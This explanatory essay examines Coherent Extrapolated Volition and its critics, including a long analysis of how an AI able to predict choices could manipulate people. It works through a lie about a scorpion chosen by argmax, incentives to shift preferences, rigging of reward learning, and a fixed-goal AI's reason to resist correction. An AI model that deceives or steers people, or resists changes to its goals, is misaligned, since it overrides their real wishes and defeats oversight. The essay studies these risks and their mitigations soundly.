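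The question must also be definite for a prediction to be right or wrong. The essay *coherent extrapolated dreaming* observes that CEV suggests some of the changes that lead a person to wisdom but does not specify them exactly. A person asked today how to trade honesty off against courage may give a muddled answer, and a wiser version of them might be less confused. But a year of argument with friends and a year of solitary study might both make that person wiser and leave them with different answers. An AI with a flawless model of the person could predict both answers, but the predictions would not determine which one it should use.

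Yudkowsky doesn't expect the AI to find a single answer. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he describes its task as closer to "superpose the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species". A person is in reflective equilibrium when their principles no longer conflict with their judgements about particular cases. People might reach several such states, and the AI would have to consider all of them together.

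Regret is easier to define because real people feel it, as Fred would if he opened box A. Yudkowsky wants the AI to look for regret on a much larger scale, including the "predictable moral revulsions of tomorrow's selves". If people object to something, the rules change, and "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". He has in mind practices that seem as normal today as slavery once did. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

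Avoiding regret is not the same as following volition, though, because people can regret good decisions, for instance after an unlucky result. An AI that only minimised regret might keep them from making such decisions.

A forecast of regret also depends on what the AI does. If the AI predicts Fred's disappointment and then hands him box B, it makes its own forecast false. It therefore needs a set of conditional forecasts, one for each action it might take. Yudkowsky saw a difficulty here, because CEV looks ahead to find what future people will value, but its own output would be one of the main forces shaping that future. He was still working out the order in which the AI should do its calculations to avoid an infinite recursion.

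### When the AI should wait

The AI must also recognise where there is nothing yet to predict, and wait for people to decide. Their decisions may change their extrapolated volition, so even an accurate extrapolation can go out of date.

Yudkowsky gives another reason why a forecast can't replace the decision. He doubts that there is one grand moral theory to discover, so people will have to settle some moral questions by deciding. If they got into the habit of asking the AI what they would conclude after long thought, it might eventually have to reply, "The only answering procedure you know is asking your volition," because it can't predict how people would reason if they have no way of reasoning of their own.

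The AI is meant to wait only until people are wise and experienced enough that their choices mostly match what they would want on reflection. Yudkowsky expects their direct votes to take over then. Until that point, the AI has to distinguish questions that are open from questions it merely finds hard. Both show up as spread, but better computers could help only with the hard ones. Waiting seems safe in either case if it does little harm. In an emergency, however, an AI that mistook its own ignorance for an open question would fail to act when people would have wanted help.

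### Chance, and the people inside the model

Yudkowsky does not think anyone could simulate people perfectly, whatever their computing power or moral rules, because quantum events would make the simulated person and the real one diverge. Someone might get around this by running human minds as programs on hardware sealed off from the outside world, but even then there would be no way to extrapolate humanity perfectly before running the process. He doubts that even a superintelligence could predict that a particular person will walk into a barbershop in Spokane five years from now. The AI would have to settle for predicting general features of the outcome with fairly high confidence.

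An accurate simulation also raises a moral problem. A model detailed enough to predict how Fred would think about a question over fifty years might be conscious. The AI would then have created a person to consult him, and perhaps many slightly different versions of him. These people might suffer, and the AI would presumably switch them off afterwards.

Yudkowsky first replies that prediction needn't go that far. He can imagine what other people would do, at least roughly, without creating new people in his head. But he accepts that a ban on conscious simulations may limit how accurately the AI can predict an individual. Worse, he says, the ban might bias the predictions systematically, stop the extrapolation from getting started, or block it on particular moral questions.

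Yudkowsky gives the example of deciding what counts as a "sentient" simulation. People disagree about this, and builders might like to leave it to humanity's extrapolated volition, but the AI would need to know which simulations are permissible before it could work out that volition. The programmers would have to choose a provisional rule, and a cautious one might make the predictions worse. He had no solution and asked readers to raise the question again in a year.

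He thought some failures would become apparent. If human judgement depended on hidden powers of carbon atoms that silicon lacks, the AI would find that it couldn't predict people's moral judgements, and the attempt would end early and harmlessly. It would also end if the AI learned to predict people well and then predicted that they wouldn't want a machine without an immortal soul to predict them. Predicting moral judgements is a useful test because real people can report theirs today. But passing it would be weaker evidence than it looks, because a model could match ordinary judgements closely and still be wrong about how they would change after fifty more years of life.

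### Why a population may be easier to predict

CEV has to predict humanity's shared wishes, which may be easier to predict than any one person's. In Yudkowsky's example, an approximate extrapolation gives a 99% probability that a perfect one would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some proposition. He suggests that a prediction like this might be enough to write a successor to the first procedure and set up a good place to live until people can vote directly.

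Polling works on the same principle. Suppose 80% of improved humanity would agree, and the AI could find out for certain what some randomly chosen people would say. The number it would need for an estimate within two percentage points, 99% of the time, is

0.8 × 0.2 × (2.576 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,650 people.

The result would reveal little about any one of the others. If the AI guessed that each of them agreed, it would be wrong about one in five.

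Averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If the AI's method overestimates by ten percentage points how likely each person's improved self is to agree, it will report 80% when the truth is 70%, even if it includes all of humanity. A ban on conscious simulations could cause this kind of shared error. To justify 99% confidence, the AI would therefore have to allow for faults in its method, and there are no improved people to check its predictions against.

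Yudkowsky describes detailed models of individuals and their social lives to define what the AI should approximate, but he thinks much cruder guesses might get some of the answer right. He also expects people to want only "emergency first aid" from CEV, so the AI could choose an action that is good enough across the range of likely wishes, even if it might not be the best one for any actual person. He thinks people's wishes are more likely to agree when the need is more obvious. Even then, the AI couldn't decide whether to act from a figure of 80% alone, because how strongly and clearly people care also matters.

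### Hibbard's objection

Hibbard thought the theory was wrong to treat extrapolation as a special feature of a friendly AI. In his account, being intelligent means modeling the world and using the model to predict what will serve one's values. Any intelligent system therefore extrapolates, so extrapolation belongs in a theory of intelligence.

He is right about the ability. A machine that wanted only paperclips would predict people's behavior if they were in its way, and the Busy Child predicts its guards. An AI following CEV differs because it would predict what Fred would want if he were wiser, and take the answer as its goal. The paperclip machine would have no use for that answer, except perhaps to manipulate him.

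Hibbard found CEV similar to his own proposal, apart from the question of prediction. His AI would recognise human happiness and unhappiness, combine everyone's into one value with extra weight on unhappiness and on the long term, and learn what raises that value. The proposals differ over the pill that would make Fred delighted with an empty box. The pill raises Fred's happiness, which Hibbard's AI values, but CEV is based on what Fred would want, and he would still have chosen the diamond.

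Hibbard also thought Yudkowsky's treatment of emotion was inconsistent, because Yudkowsky ridicules an AI that mistakes tiny smiley faces for happy people yet relies on one that can tell when people scream. Hibbard argued that a superintelligence would know a person from a drawing. It surely would, but Yudkowsky's example is about the goals the AI learned in training. An AI can know that a smiley face isn't a person and still have the goal of producing more smiley faces.

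A larger difference is that Hibbard wanted the AI and humanity to keep interacting, whereas he took CEV to compute a "final" volition in advance. "Final" is too strong, since CEV can revise or replace itself, but he had identified a real weakness. An AI that keeps dealing with living people can check its predictions against their reactions, which it can't do when it calculates what improved people would want. But people react only after the AI has acted, and by then the chickens may be gone and the people may no longer want what they wanted before.

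## The case for acting on extrapolated wishes

Defenders of CEV accept that the AI must work without people's reactions because they think the simpler goals are worse. They argue for CEV largely by showing how those goals fail.

The simplest goal for an AI is to do what people ask. In another version of Arbital's orange juice story, the juice is poisoned and the friend who asks for it doesn't know. Bringing the juice would be obedient but wouldn't help the friend. Even if the genie warns Fred about a wish before granting it, and the wish kills him, Yudkowsky doesn't "see much of a moral distinction" between granting it and shooting him. That is a strong claim, since people normally let adults ignore warnings about their own safety. It is easier to accept for wishes that would harm everybody else as well.

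### Values that their authors can't take back

A fixed list of values might prevent that kind of accident, but it would preserve its authors' mistakes. Yudkowsky complained in 2004 that everyone had Four Great Moral Principles to program into an AI, and nobody asked what would happen if the principles were wrong. He didn't trust himself with the job either, and expected that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. He wrote that at sixteen he thought he only had to build a powerful self-improving process and let it run, and that he didn't admit there was a problem until he was twenty.

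A longer list of values would still have gaps. The philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake includes life, health, pleasure and more than 25 others, and Arbital confidently describes even this list as incomplete. Popular values have a similar problem. Someone who wants an AI to pursue liberal democratic values would probably want to adjust the definition after further discussion, and by then it might be too late. An AI that maximises a fixed measure of value has a reason to stop people from changing that measure, because a changed AI would score lower on the current measure.

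Arbital's main example is again the ancient Greeks, this time before they have chosen a goal. They would tell a superintelligence to fill the future with glorious deaths in battle. Modern readers can see that the Greeks shouldn't fix that goal for ever, but may find it harder to say what the Greeks should do instead.

The AI's designers could tell it to let values change, but values can change for the worse. They could have it predict what civilisation will believe in a thousand years and adopt those beliefs. But the AI's own actions would affect the answer, and if it did nothing, people might modify their brains and accidentally leave themselves in a permanent, blissful stupor. The designers could also tell it to do what is right, but the word "right" doesn't give the AI a question whose answer it can compute.

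Arbital's solution is for the Greeks to describe which changes of mind count as improvements, such as those that come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. A Greek general could accept this description without knowing that such changes might lead him to stop valuing glorious death.

The example is a good argument against fixed goals but a weaker one for extrapolation, because nobody knows what the general would end up believing. He might learn every fact and hear every argument and still believe that dying in battle is the best thing a man can do. The Greeks could also have built a machine with a much smaller job, which is close to what Yudkowsky later recommended.

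### Whether people are good enough

A critic might object that if most people are selfish or cruel, a machine that acts on their wishes might be no better. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who calls humanity rotten is comparing it with something nicer that a human brain came up with. He wants CEV to draw on the part of a person that reacts to a horrible future with "Yuck", rather than the part that imagined it.

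He makes the same point about programmers who would like to extrapolate compassion and leave out hatred. Something in them judges compassion to be better, and he would rather have the AI extrapolate everyone's ability to make such judgments than have the programmers guess which emotions are good. People who are certain of a moral theory don't have to give it up either. If every open-minded person who heard the argument for it would agree, extrapolated humanity will agree too.

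He also hopes that the kinder wishes will prevail, because the wishes of Catholics and Protestants in Belfast who hate each other cancel out, while those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up. Other disagreements rest on factual mistakes, or on impulses that people would rather not have, so they should shrink as people learn more and become more like the people they wish to be.

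Adding up everyone's wishes doesn't always give a good result. Hatreds add up when many groups hate the same small one, and love can produce conflict when two religions each want to save everybody from the other. Yudkowsky himself called a selfish majority "a real possibility".

### Agreeing on a method before anyone knows the answer

People who expect to disagree about values might still agree on a way to settle them. Arbital compares them to two physicists. Millikan thinks an electron has a mass of 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams, a million times less. Neither wants an AI that takes the other's figure for granted. A compromise of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ grams would be a thousand times too small for Millikan and a thousand times too large for Nannikan. But both could accept an AI that starts with probability theory and a preference for simple explanations, and then works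 out the mass for itself. (Millikan's figure is the right one.)

In the moral case, Alice may suspect that her extrapolated wishes differ from Bob's. But before anyone has computed either, she will struggle to persuade Carol, Dennis and Evelyn that the AI should follow hers, because they have no reason to think her wishes are closer to their own than Bob's are. Extrapolating everyone's wishes is then an obvious option for them to agree on. Game theorists call this a Schelling point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too.

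Bostrom adds that people who are sure of their views should find CEV especially easy to accept. If they are right, better-informed people will agree with them, so they can expect to get what they want without fighting for it.

Yudkowsky tested the idea by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are competent enough to build a superintelligence and terrified of ruining the future of Islam. They ask themselves how they would advise an atheistic American Jew who was building one. He wouldn't follow the Qur'an if they told him to, but they can advise him not to trust his present self and to extrapolate what he would want if he knew more. They would like him to include only Muslims in the extrapolation, but he wouldn't accept that either, so they tell him to include the whole world. Yudkowsky takes this as advice to himself. The argument is clever, but it depends on programmers who already fear that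 they are wrong and are willing to see themselves from an enemy's side.

The comparison with physics has a more basic weakness. An electron has the same mass whoever measures it, so Nannikan should give in when the result arrives. According to Arbital, it is unlikely that all humans have the same moral question in mind. If they don't, Alice and Bob are more like physicists measuring two different particles. If CEV's answer differs from Bob's, he learns something about what other people would want, but not necessarily that he was wrong. Yudkowsky likewise wrote in 2004 that he would have no obligation to change his own opinions to match a CEV.

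The agreement therefore has to hold even if someone loses out. Arbital notes that it is easier to agree before the AI has produced an answer, and suggests setting up commitments and checks early so that whoever builds the AI is still working on CEV. CEV itself does not provide these commitments. People who already want to honour everyone's wishes have little to fight about, but others would need some other reason to keep their word.

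People may not agree that everyone alive should count equally. In a comment on the Arbital page, one reader lists other ways to share out influence. Carol, who is rich, might want to base it on people's present influence in the world. Dennis might count everyone who has ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, might count future generations. The reader also objects that counting all living people equally would greatly reduce the influence of AI researchers, investors and regulators, which seems a poor way to prevent conflict among them.

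Arbital defends the equal count partly because living people can get angry or withdraw their support if the project leaves them out, while the dead and nonhuman animals can't. The count also includes young children and tribes that have never heard of AI, because ignoring them would be unkind, even though they have no more power to object than the dead do. The rule therefore rests on fairness as well as bargaining power. Its simplicity helps in a negotiation, but Carol might still hold out for more.

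Whether the head of an AI laboratory should join a joint CEV project depends on what she thinks will happen without an agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she thinks racing ahead has a 10% chance of producing exactly the future she wants and a 90% chance of killing everyone. The joint project has a 50% chance of working, and also kills everyone if it fails. Counting extinction as zero, she does better to join if she expects the project's result to be more than a fifth as good as her ideal (0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2). If she thought racing had a 45% chance of success, the result would have to be more than nine-tenths as good. The case for cooperation is therefore strongest for people who think a race would probably end in disaster.

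In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka (2026) argues that people also exaggerate how bad it would be to lose. Habryka thinks that rulers like Putin commit many of their worst acts to stay in power, and that Putin would probably want a world full of flourishing people if his power were secure and he could learn and reflect as much as he liked. Habryka still wants the extrapolation process to represent people broadly, partly to avoid arms races. Some commenters disagreed, and one thought that Putin with a human-level AI would be worse than extinction. Neither side has evidence about what a dictator would want after unlimited reflection.

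The economist Robin Hanson doubted that the rest of the world would see CEV as a fair settlement. In a comment on *What I Think, If Not Why*, he told Yudkowsky that an AI devoted to a fair procedure would still be following its maker's preference, and that many people would regard the attempt to build it as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that offering to share a pie equally is morally very different from grabbing all of it. This answers the charge of selfishness well, but some people may not want anyone to divide the pie, and they would have to live with the AI too.

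### First aid, and then a vote

Yudkowsky expects life with the AI to be fairly free. He expects people to want "emergency first aid", a limited set of measures on which their wishes mostly agree. These measures would not do humanity's work or decide people's futures. When a reader, Samantha Atkins, asked why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead of accepting an alien "gift", he answered that CEV would give people "a breathing space to grow up". Because humans would have built CEV to fix things, he would still call this humanity solving its own problems.

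In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky hopes for a future in which the AI sets up a world with better rules, becomes less prominent, and finally shuts itself down when people no longer need it. He writes that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and tried to do things on his behalf. But he won't program this future into the AI, because that would impose his own values on everyone. He only predicts that the AI would step back, and CEV would still provide an AI that managed everything if extrapolated humanity wanted one.

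Bostrom sees this openness as an advantage. CEV doesn't commit people to a superintelligence that watches over them for ever, and it leaves the long-term future to humanity instead of a few programmers.

The system would also shut down if that were people's extrapolated wish. Yudkowsky didn't want to add a separate rule for this, because the AI's job already includes it. A protest by living people would count too, but the AI might give more weight to what the protesters would say later.

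The move to direct voting needs no special rule either. Once Fred can see inside the boxes, he asks for B himself, and a helper who follows his volition can do as he says. If the same became true of most people on most questions, their votes would determine what the AI did, without anyone setting a date for the switch.

This approach is weak because the AI uses its own model of Fred to judge whether he has learned enough. If the model wrongly implies that a wiser Fred would dislike diamonds, the AI will treat his well-informed request for B as another mistake, and the handover may never happen. A fixed handover date would avoid this problem but might come before people were ready.

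Yudkowsky doesn't want people to treat the AI as an authority in the meantime. He guesses that the AI would hurt people by arguing with them or even showing its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies. This might protect their independence, but they would have to judge the AI by its results without knowing its reasons. Yudkowsky also accepts that before direct voting it would be hard to say who was morally responsible for a particular choice.

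### A goal for the second AI

Arbital advises against making CEV the goal of the first advanced AI. The AI would work on its own at an open-ended task, which is harder to make safe than a limited one. Its goal involves recursion, and even phrases like "know more" seem to depend on value judgements. Builders might first have to build a system that can learn goals, then teach it to do what they know they mean, and only then tell it to carry out CEV.

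Unless advanced AI is more than about twenty years away, Arbital recommends starting with a "Task AGI", a general AI that does some relatively simple job that is enough to get humanity out of immediate danger. CEV is then a plan for what to do next, which everyone could agree on in advance. The first AI would be easier to build safely this way, but whoever controls a machine that powerful may be able to ignore the agreement.

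Yudkowsky had become even more doubtful by 2023, when he added a note to the page agreeing with Thomas Cederborg that one way of bargaining between people's wishes could give a few malicious people enormous power. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that he might be such a person himself. He concluded that people of present human intelligence probably shouldn't attempt CEV, even with a long time to deliberate.

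In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's web page *Aligned to whom?*, they call CEV "our own stab" at answering that question. They recommend extrapolating the wishes of all living humans, as the obvious default for people who disagree rather than as an ideal. Other beings would have some influence through the humans who care about them. Where moral disagreements are fundamental, the AI would look for shared higher-level principles to fall back on. It would need to solve only enough of humanity's problems to make a catastrophe unlikely.

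Yudkowsky and Soares see Coherent Extrapolated Volition mostly as a distraction at present. They argue that nobody can get any particular goal into an AI, so it doesn't yet matter which goal would be best. They also worry that discussing what to do with a superintelligence makes it sound like a prize and encourages a race to build one. They call superintelligence "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp". They want governments to ban its development, and think people can agree on a ban without agreeing on values.

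Their claim about goals is stronger than their argument requires. Anthropic already uses a written account of values to train Claude, but the argument needs only the narrower claim that nobody can aim a superintelligence precisely and robustly. In *The Problem*, which Yudkowsky and Soares helped to write, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. Yudkowsky has continued to press for a legal remedy, including in an April 2026 post called *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

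Soares deliberately leaves CEV out of *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, partly because he has found that a fair number of people hear such plans as just one more competing political position. That is awkward for CEV, which is supposed to appeal because political opponents could agree on it.

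## The objection that a system able to predict choices could steer them

Even political opponents who agreed on CEV would have to live with a machine that had an extremely detailed model of them. The worry is that it could get them to choose whatever it intended, which would take both ability and motive. If the model predicts their choices well enough, the AI may also be able to use it to change those choices. If the AI's score depends on satisfying people, it would have a motive to change what they want, because doing so could raise its score.

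### Picking the message that works

Suppose a system's model of Fred gives the probability that he will make choice c after hearing message m, written P(c | m). To forecast his choice, the system looks up the message he is going to hear. To steer him, it looks up every message it could send, and sends the one that makes the choice it wants most likely:

m* = argmax P(c | m), over all messages m

"Argmax" means the message for which the probability is highest. Here are some invented figures for the two boxes, when Fred wrongly believes that the diamond is in A:

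| Message | Fred asks for A | Fred asks for B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 10% |
| "The diamond is in box B" (true) | 15% | 85% |
| "There is a scorpion in box A" (false) | 5% | 95% |

A system designed to get Fred to ask for B will lie about the scorpion, because the lie has a 95% chance of working, the truth has an 85% chance, and the formula gives no weight to honesty. A system designed to get him to ask for A will keep quiet and rely on his mistake to lead him to A. Silence is one of the options in the table, so a system may be steering Fred even if it never speaks to him.

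To steer people's choices, a system must know what effect a message would have on them, but it can predict choices well without knowing this. For example, a shop's records may show that people who get its wine catalogue buy more wine, perhaps because the shop sends the catalogue to wine drinkers. Those records predict sales, but they don't show what would happen if the shop sent the catalogue to a teetotaller. CEV needs the same causal knowledge as steering, because extrapolation depends on it.

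The messages also have to affect what Fred chooses. If he asked for B 10% of the time whatever he heard, no message could steer him. Experiments on people, described later, give some idea of how large such effects are.

To steer people, even an AI that could perfectly predict their response to every message would need some reason to prefer one choice over another. A doctor may know exactly which words would frighten a patient into an operation, and never use them.

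### A motive to change what people want

An AI told to follow instructions can have a reason to steer the person giving them. Yudkowsky's 2016 note *User maximization* considers an AI told to maximise the probability that it carries out its user's instructions. If the formula it maximises treats those instructions as a variable rather than a constant, the AI can do better by getting the user to give it easier ones. Yudkowsky's *User manipulation* applies this to the limited "Task AGI" that Arbital recommends building before CEV. By default, such an AI will forecast more success in futures where its users ask for less.

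What people want can be a variable in the same way. Suppose a person values X at 10, and the AI has a 30% chance of providing it. If the AI persuaded the person to want Y instead, they would value Y at 8, and the AI would have a 95% chance of providing that. If it multiplies each value by the chance of success, and uses whatever the person wants at the time, the scores are:

- Serve the present wish: 10 × 0.30 = 3.0
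- Persuade first, then serve the new wish: 8 × 0.95 = 7.6

The score more than doubles, although the person values Y less than they valued X. With a 95% chance of success, persuasion raises the score as long as they come to value Y at more than about 3.2. This would be a preference shift, which happens when the system that serves a person changes what they want. It doesn't require malice or even lying. Any AI that aims at people's later reactions, including the one Hibbard proposed, has some incentive to cause such shifts.

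*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a general model of the problem. The model extends the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of an AI that makes a series of decisions. A Markov decision process has a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward for each step. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

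Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they judge what happens. An action can change θ as well as the situation, so the same person can give the same event different rewards before and after the change. The instruction "maximise the reward" is then incomplete, because somebody still has to choose whether the person's earlier or later judgement counts.

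In their simplest example, an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Bob would now rate seeing it at −100, but once he believed it, he would rate seeing more at +100. Suppose the AI scores each step by Bob's rating at the time, and doing nothing scores zero. It loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on every later one, so it is ahead from the third step on, and by 800 after ten. It therefore converts him, although he objects at the start.

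No policy is best by both Bob's original preferences and his changed ones, and the mathematics doesn't determine which to trust. The same numbers could apply if Bob dreaded exercise and came to love it, and most people would then think better of the AI's influence.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result, for a person with two possible cognitive states and a one-way switch between them. If the AI can get a higher average reward after the switch than is possible without it, and the AI plans far enough ahead, then every optimal policy makes the switch. Persuasion reduces the reward once, while the gain recurs at every step. For example, if persuading someone to want Y reduced the reward by 46 points, the gain of 4.6 points per round would make up the loss after ten rounds.

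Giving the AI a short planning horizon would remove the slower kinds of influence but not quick ones such as clickbait, which gets a click immediately but loses the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. An AI carrying out CEV would have to look far ahead anyway.

Using only people's final judgement would be even worse. In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that it can satisfy her more by soothing her worries about her health than by nagging her about her diet. She ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, so the kind of search for future regret that Yudkowsky wants the AI to carry out would find nothing wrong.

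### The reply: keep the wishes people started with

Defenders of CEV can reply that it isn't meant to aim at whatever people end up wanting. Yudkowsky bases the first extrapolation on "those billions now in existence". On this reading, the AI judges every outcome by the extrapolated wishes of people as they were at the start, whatever they come to want afterwards. Suppose the person in the example would value X at 9 and Y at 2 if they knew more and had thought for longer. The scores are then:

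- Serve the present wish: 9 × 0.30 = 2.7
- Persuade first, then provide Y: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9

Persuasion now lowers the score, so the AI has no incentive to send this person persuasive messages, even though it still knows which ones would work. The person might be delighted with Y once persuaded, but that delight is weighted according to their starting wishes. The low value for Y can also reflect a dislike of being talked into things.

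This reply answers the crude form of the objection, but it depends on the AI estimating those starting wishes correctly. If the AI puts the value of Y at 5 when it is really 2, persuasion scores 5 × 0.95 = 4.75, and the AI goes ahead with the shift. A smaller error would be enough, because any estimate above about 2.84 gives persuasion a score above 2.7.

The error would then be hard to detect. The person now asks for Y, gets it and doesn't complain, so if the AI checked its estimate by asking them, their answer would match it.

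Such errors are more likely to matter when the AI searches through many options, because picking the highest score tends to favor overestimates. Suppose the AI considers a hundred possible shifts, all of them bad, and each has an independent 5% chance of an error large enough to make it look good. The chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%.

A safety margin would help. The mistaken estimate puts the shift to Y ahead by 2.05 points, so requiring a lead of 3 would block it. Yudkowsky's caution about saying "yes" has a similar effect, but it might be missing from the starting procedure. A margin also blocks good changes that offer small gains.

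### What makes a standard fixed

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) describe precisely what the reply requires. They study agents that act on a goal while still learning it. They call the learning process "uninfluenceable" if facts about the world settle the goal and the agent can only discover them, and "riggable" if the agent's actions can change which goal it should expect to learn.

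In the paper's example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. A banker's life scores 10 and a doctor's scores 1, because banking is the easier goal to achieve. If the parents agree, it doesn't matter which one the child asks, and the child learns something by asking. But if the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", then asking the mother is a way of choosing the higher-scoring goal rather than learning which goal to pursue.

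An agent will even make sacrifices to rig the result. Suppose the father is at home, and reaching the mother takes 5 points off the child's score. The score as a banker would fall from 10 to 5, and the score as a doctor from 1 to −4. Reaching the mother is wasteful by either standard, but the child does it because 5 as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor.

Preventing the agent from changing the average result isn't enough. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that will be assigned white or black by a coin toss, with the goal that its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it will want black to win if it plays white, and white to win if it plays black. Each goal still has a 50% chance, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

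By this test, facts about the past make a good standard, because an AI can't change what was in Fred's brain yesterday. But CEV also depends on what Fred would want if he were improved in certain ways, and that question needs a definite answer too. If the answer depends on the order in which the improved Fred hears the arguments, an AI that is free to pick the order can influence the answer, like the child who picks which parent to ask.

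Even a truly fixed standard doesn't prevent all influence. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he will hate it. An AI that follows his original wishes will lead him to become a poet and keep encouraging him, however miserable he is.

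Extrapolation might help Derek, who could change his mind if he knew how he would feel. It should also help Charlie, another character in the paper, who starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot that served his starting preferences would encourage those patterns. But Derek's ambition never depended on being happy, and he might keep it even if he knew how he would feel. An AI following CEV would then have to decide how much his later misery counts, and it could base that decision only on what the extrapolated Derek of today would want.

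Carroll and colleagues put CEV in a class they call "privileged reward", because it judges everything from one chosen point of view. They see nothing wrong with that if the point of view is a good one, but they think a good one is hard to choose in complex settings. Their model fits CEV imperfectly. It covers only cognitive states that the AI could bring about, and an idealised Fred's may not be among them. It also can't directly represent a wish about how one's own wishes should change, such as a wish not to be manipulated. Extrapolated volition could include such wishes, which is a point in its favour.

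### The recursion problem

People's starting wishes are hard to separate from the AI's plans. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper did not solve the problem of a possible infinite recursion, in which CEV's forecasts depend on its effects on the future and those effects depend on its forecasts.

An AI that acts on predictions of what people would want could keep reversing its own plans. Suppose it has to choose between a quiet world and an exciting one. It predicts that people would get bored in the quiet world and want excitement, but get tired in the exciting world and want quiet. Whichever world it plans for, its prediction gives it a reason to switch to the other.

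If people would instead come to love whichever world they lived in, both plans would pass the test, and the forecast would give no reason to prefer either. The AI might settle on the plan it considered first. Everyone would be content, and nobody would have lied to them, but the AI would have chosen what they want.

Under Yudkowsky's rule, such calculations may repeat until they reach a steady state, but no step may depend on its own result. This rule doesn't solve the problem, since the bored and tired people have no steady state and the contented people have two.

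A better solution is to keep the AI's forecast separate from the standard it uses to judge plans. The AI would predict how people would react to each plan, including their boredom and regret, and then work out which of the resulting futures the people of today would want on reflection. This avoids the loop, because the people of today are the same whichever plan the AI is considering. This is the most natural way to develop the defenders' reply.

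Yudkowsky's phrase "had grown up farther together" could bring the loop back, because the improved people have to grow up somewhere. If the AI models them growing up in a world it runs, its plans shape the standard again. If it models a world without any such AI, they may have little useful to say about the world real people will live in. Many of those worlds would also end early, on Yudkowsky's view of careless AI projects, because someone else would build an AI that killed everyone.

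### Votes by people the AI has already influenced

Yudkowsky expects people to start deciding by direct vote once they are wise enough. By then, they will have lived under the AI's rules, perhaps for decades, and some will have done so all their lives.

Older institutions help form every generation's opinions, so influence alone doesn't make a vote worthless. But a vote is a poor check on an AI that has a stake in the result, and it is difficult to design an AI that has none. Suppose people vote between X and Y. If the AI still scores the options by people's starting wishes, with X at 9 and Y at 2, it gains from a vote for X, even among people who have changed their minds for good reasons. If it scores them by the votes, it gains from a vote for whichever option is easier to deliver. Armstrong and colleagues warn that an agent pursuing a goal while still learning it from people has an incentive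 to influence their feedback.

The AI could instead use the votes people would have cast without its influence. But it would have to predict those votes, and holding a real vote was supposed to make such predictions unnecessary.

Yudkowsky's main protection against steering is the AI's silence. He wants "a real CEV that will shut up and help", which would stop the AI from persuading people openly. But silence was the best way to get Fred to ask for the wrong box. A silent AI would also still set the background rules of everyone's life.

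The starting point can change. Yudkowsky would begin with the people alive today and let their extrapolated majority decide whether to count chimpanzees in the next round. That majority could also decide that the next procedure should follow people's later wishes. If the first extrapolation was accurate, they would presumably allow this only with good safeguards, but otherwise the new procedure might reward the AI for changing what people want.

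### Removing the incentive without choosing the wishes

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the motive for steering without deciding which wishes are right. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to specify how it should be and deliberate action can easily harm it. The agent may respond to changes in something delicate, but it gets no credit for results it achieves by causing those changes.

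They illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns the 10 points. The modified agent calculates the value of each plan as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way.

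In the case of X and Y, the AI would calculate the benefit of persuasion as if the person still wanted X, and would find none. Farquhar and colleagues treat a frozen model of someone's preferences as a special case of their method, so their method is closely related to the defenders' reply. A more general version uses a forecast of how the preferences would have developed under some trusted default behaviour. This lets people change their minds, but somebody has to choose the default.

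Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulated recommendation service, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them, so their tastes drifted. Accurate recommendations sped up the drift because they showed users the same topics more often, but even completely random recommendations caused some. The new objective slowed the drift without meaningfully reducing the recommendations' accuracy, but didn't stop it.

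So an AI can change people without an incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method is safe only where such side effects are unlikely to be bad, which they think is hard to prove. It would be bold to assume that side effects are unlikely to be bad when a superintelligence changes whether people grow old.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement counts, and find a weakness in each. Their own most cautious proposal allows the AI to follow a policy only if every version of the person it could bring about would rate that policy at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. This would stop the AI from converting Bob, because the present Bob objects. However, doing nothing is the only policy that passes in his case, and the same may be true in many real situations.

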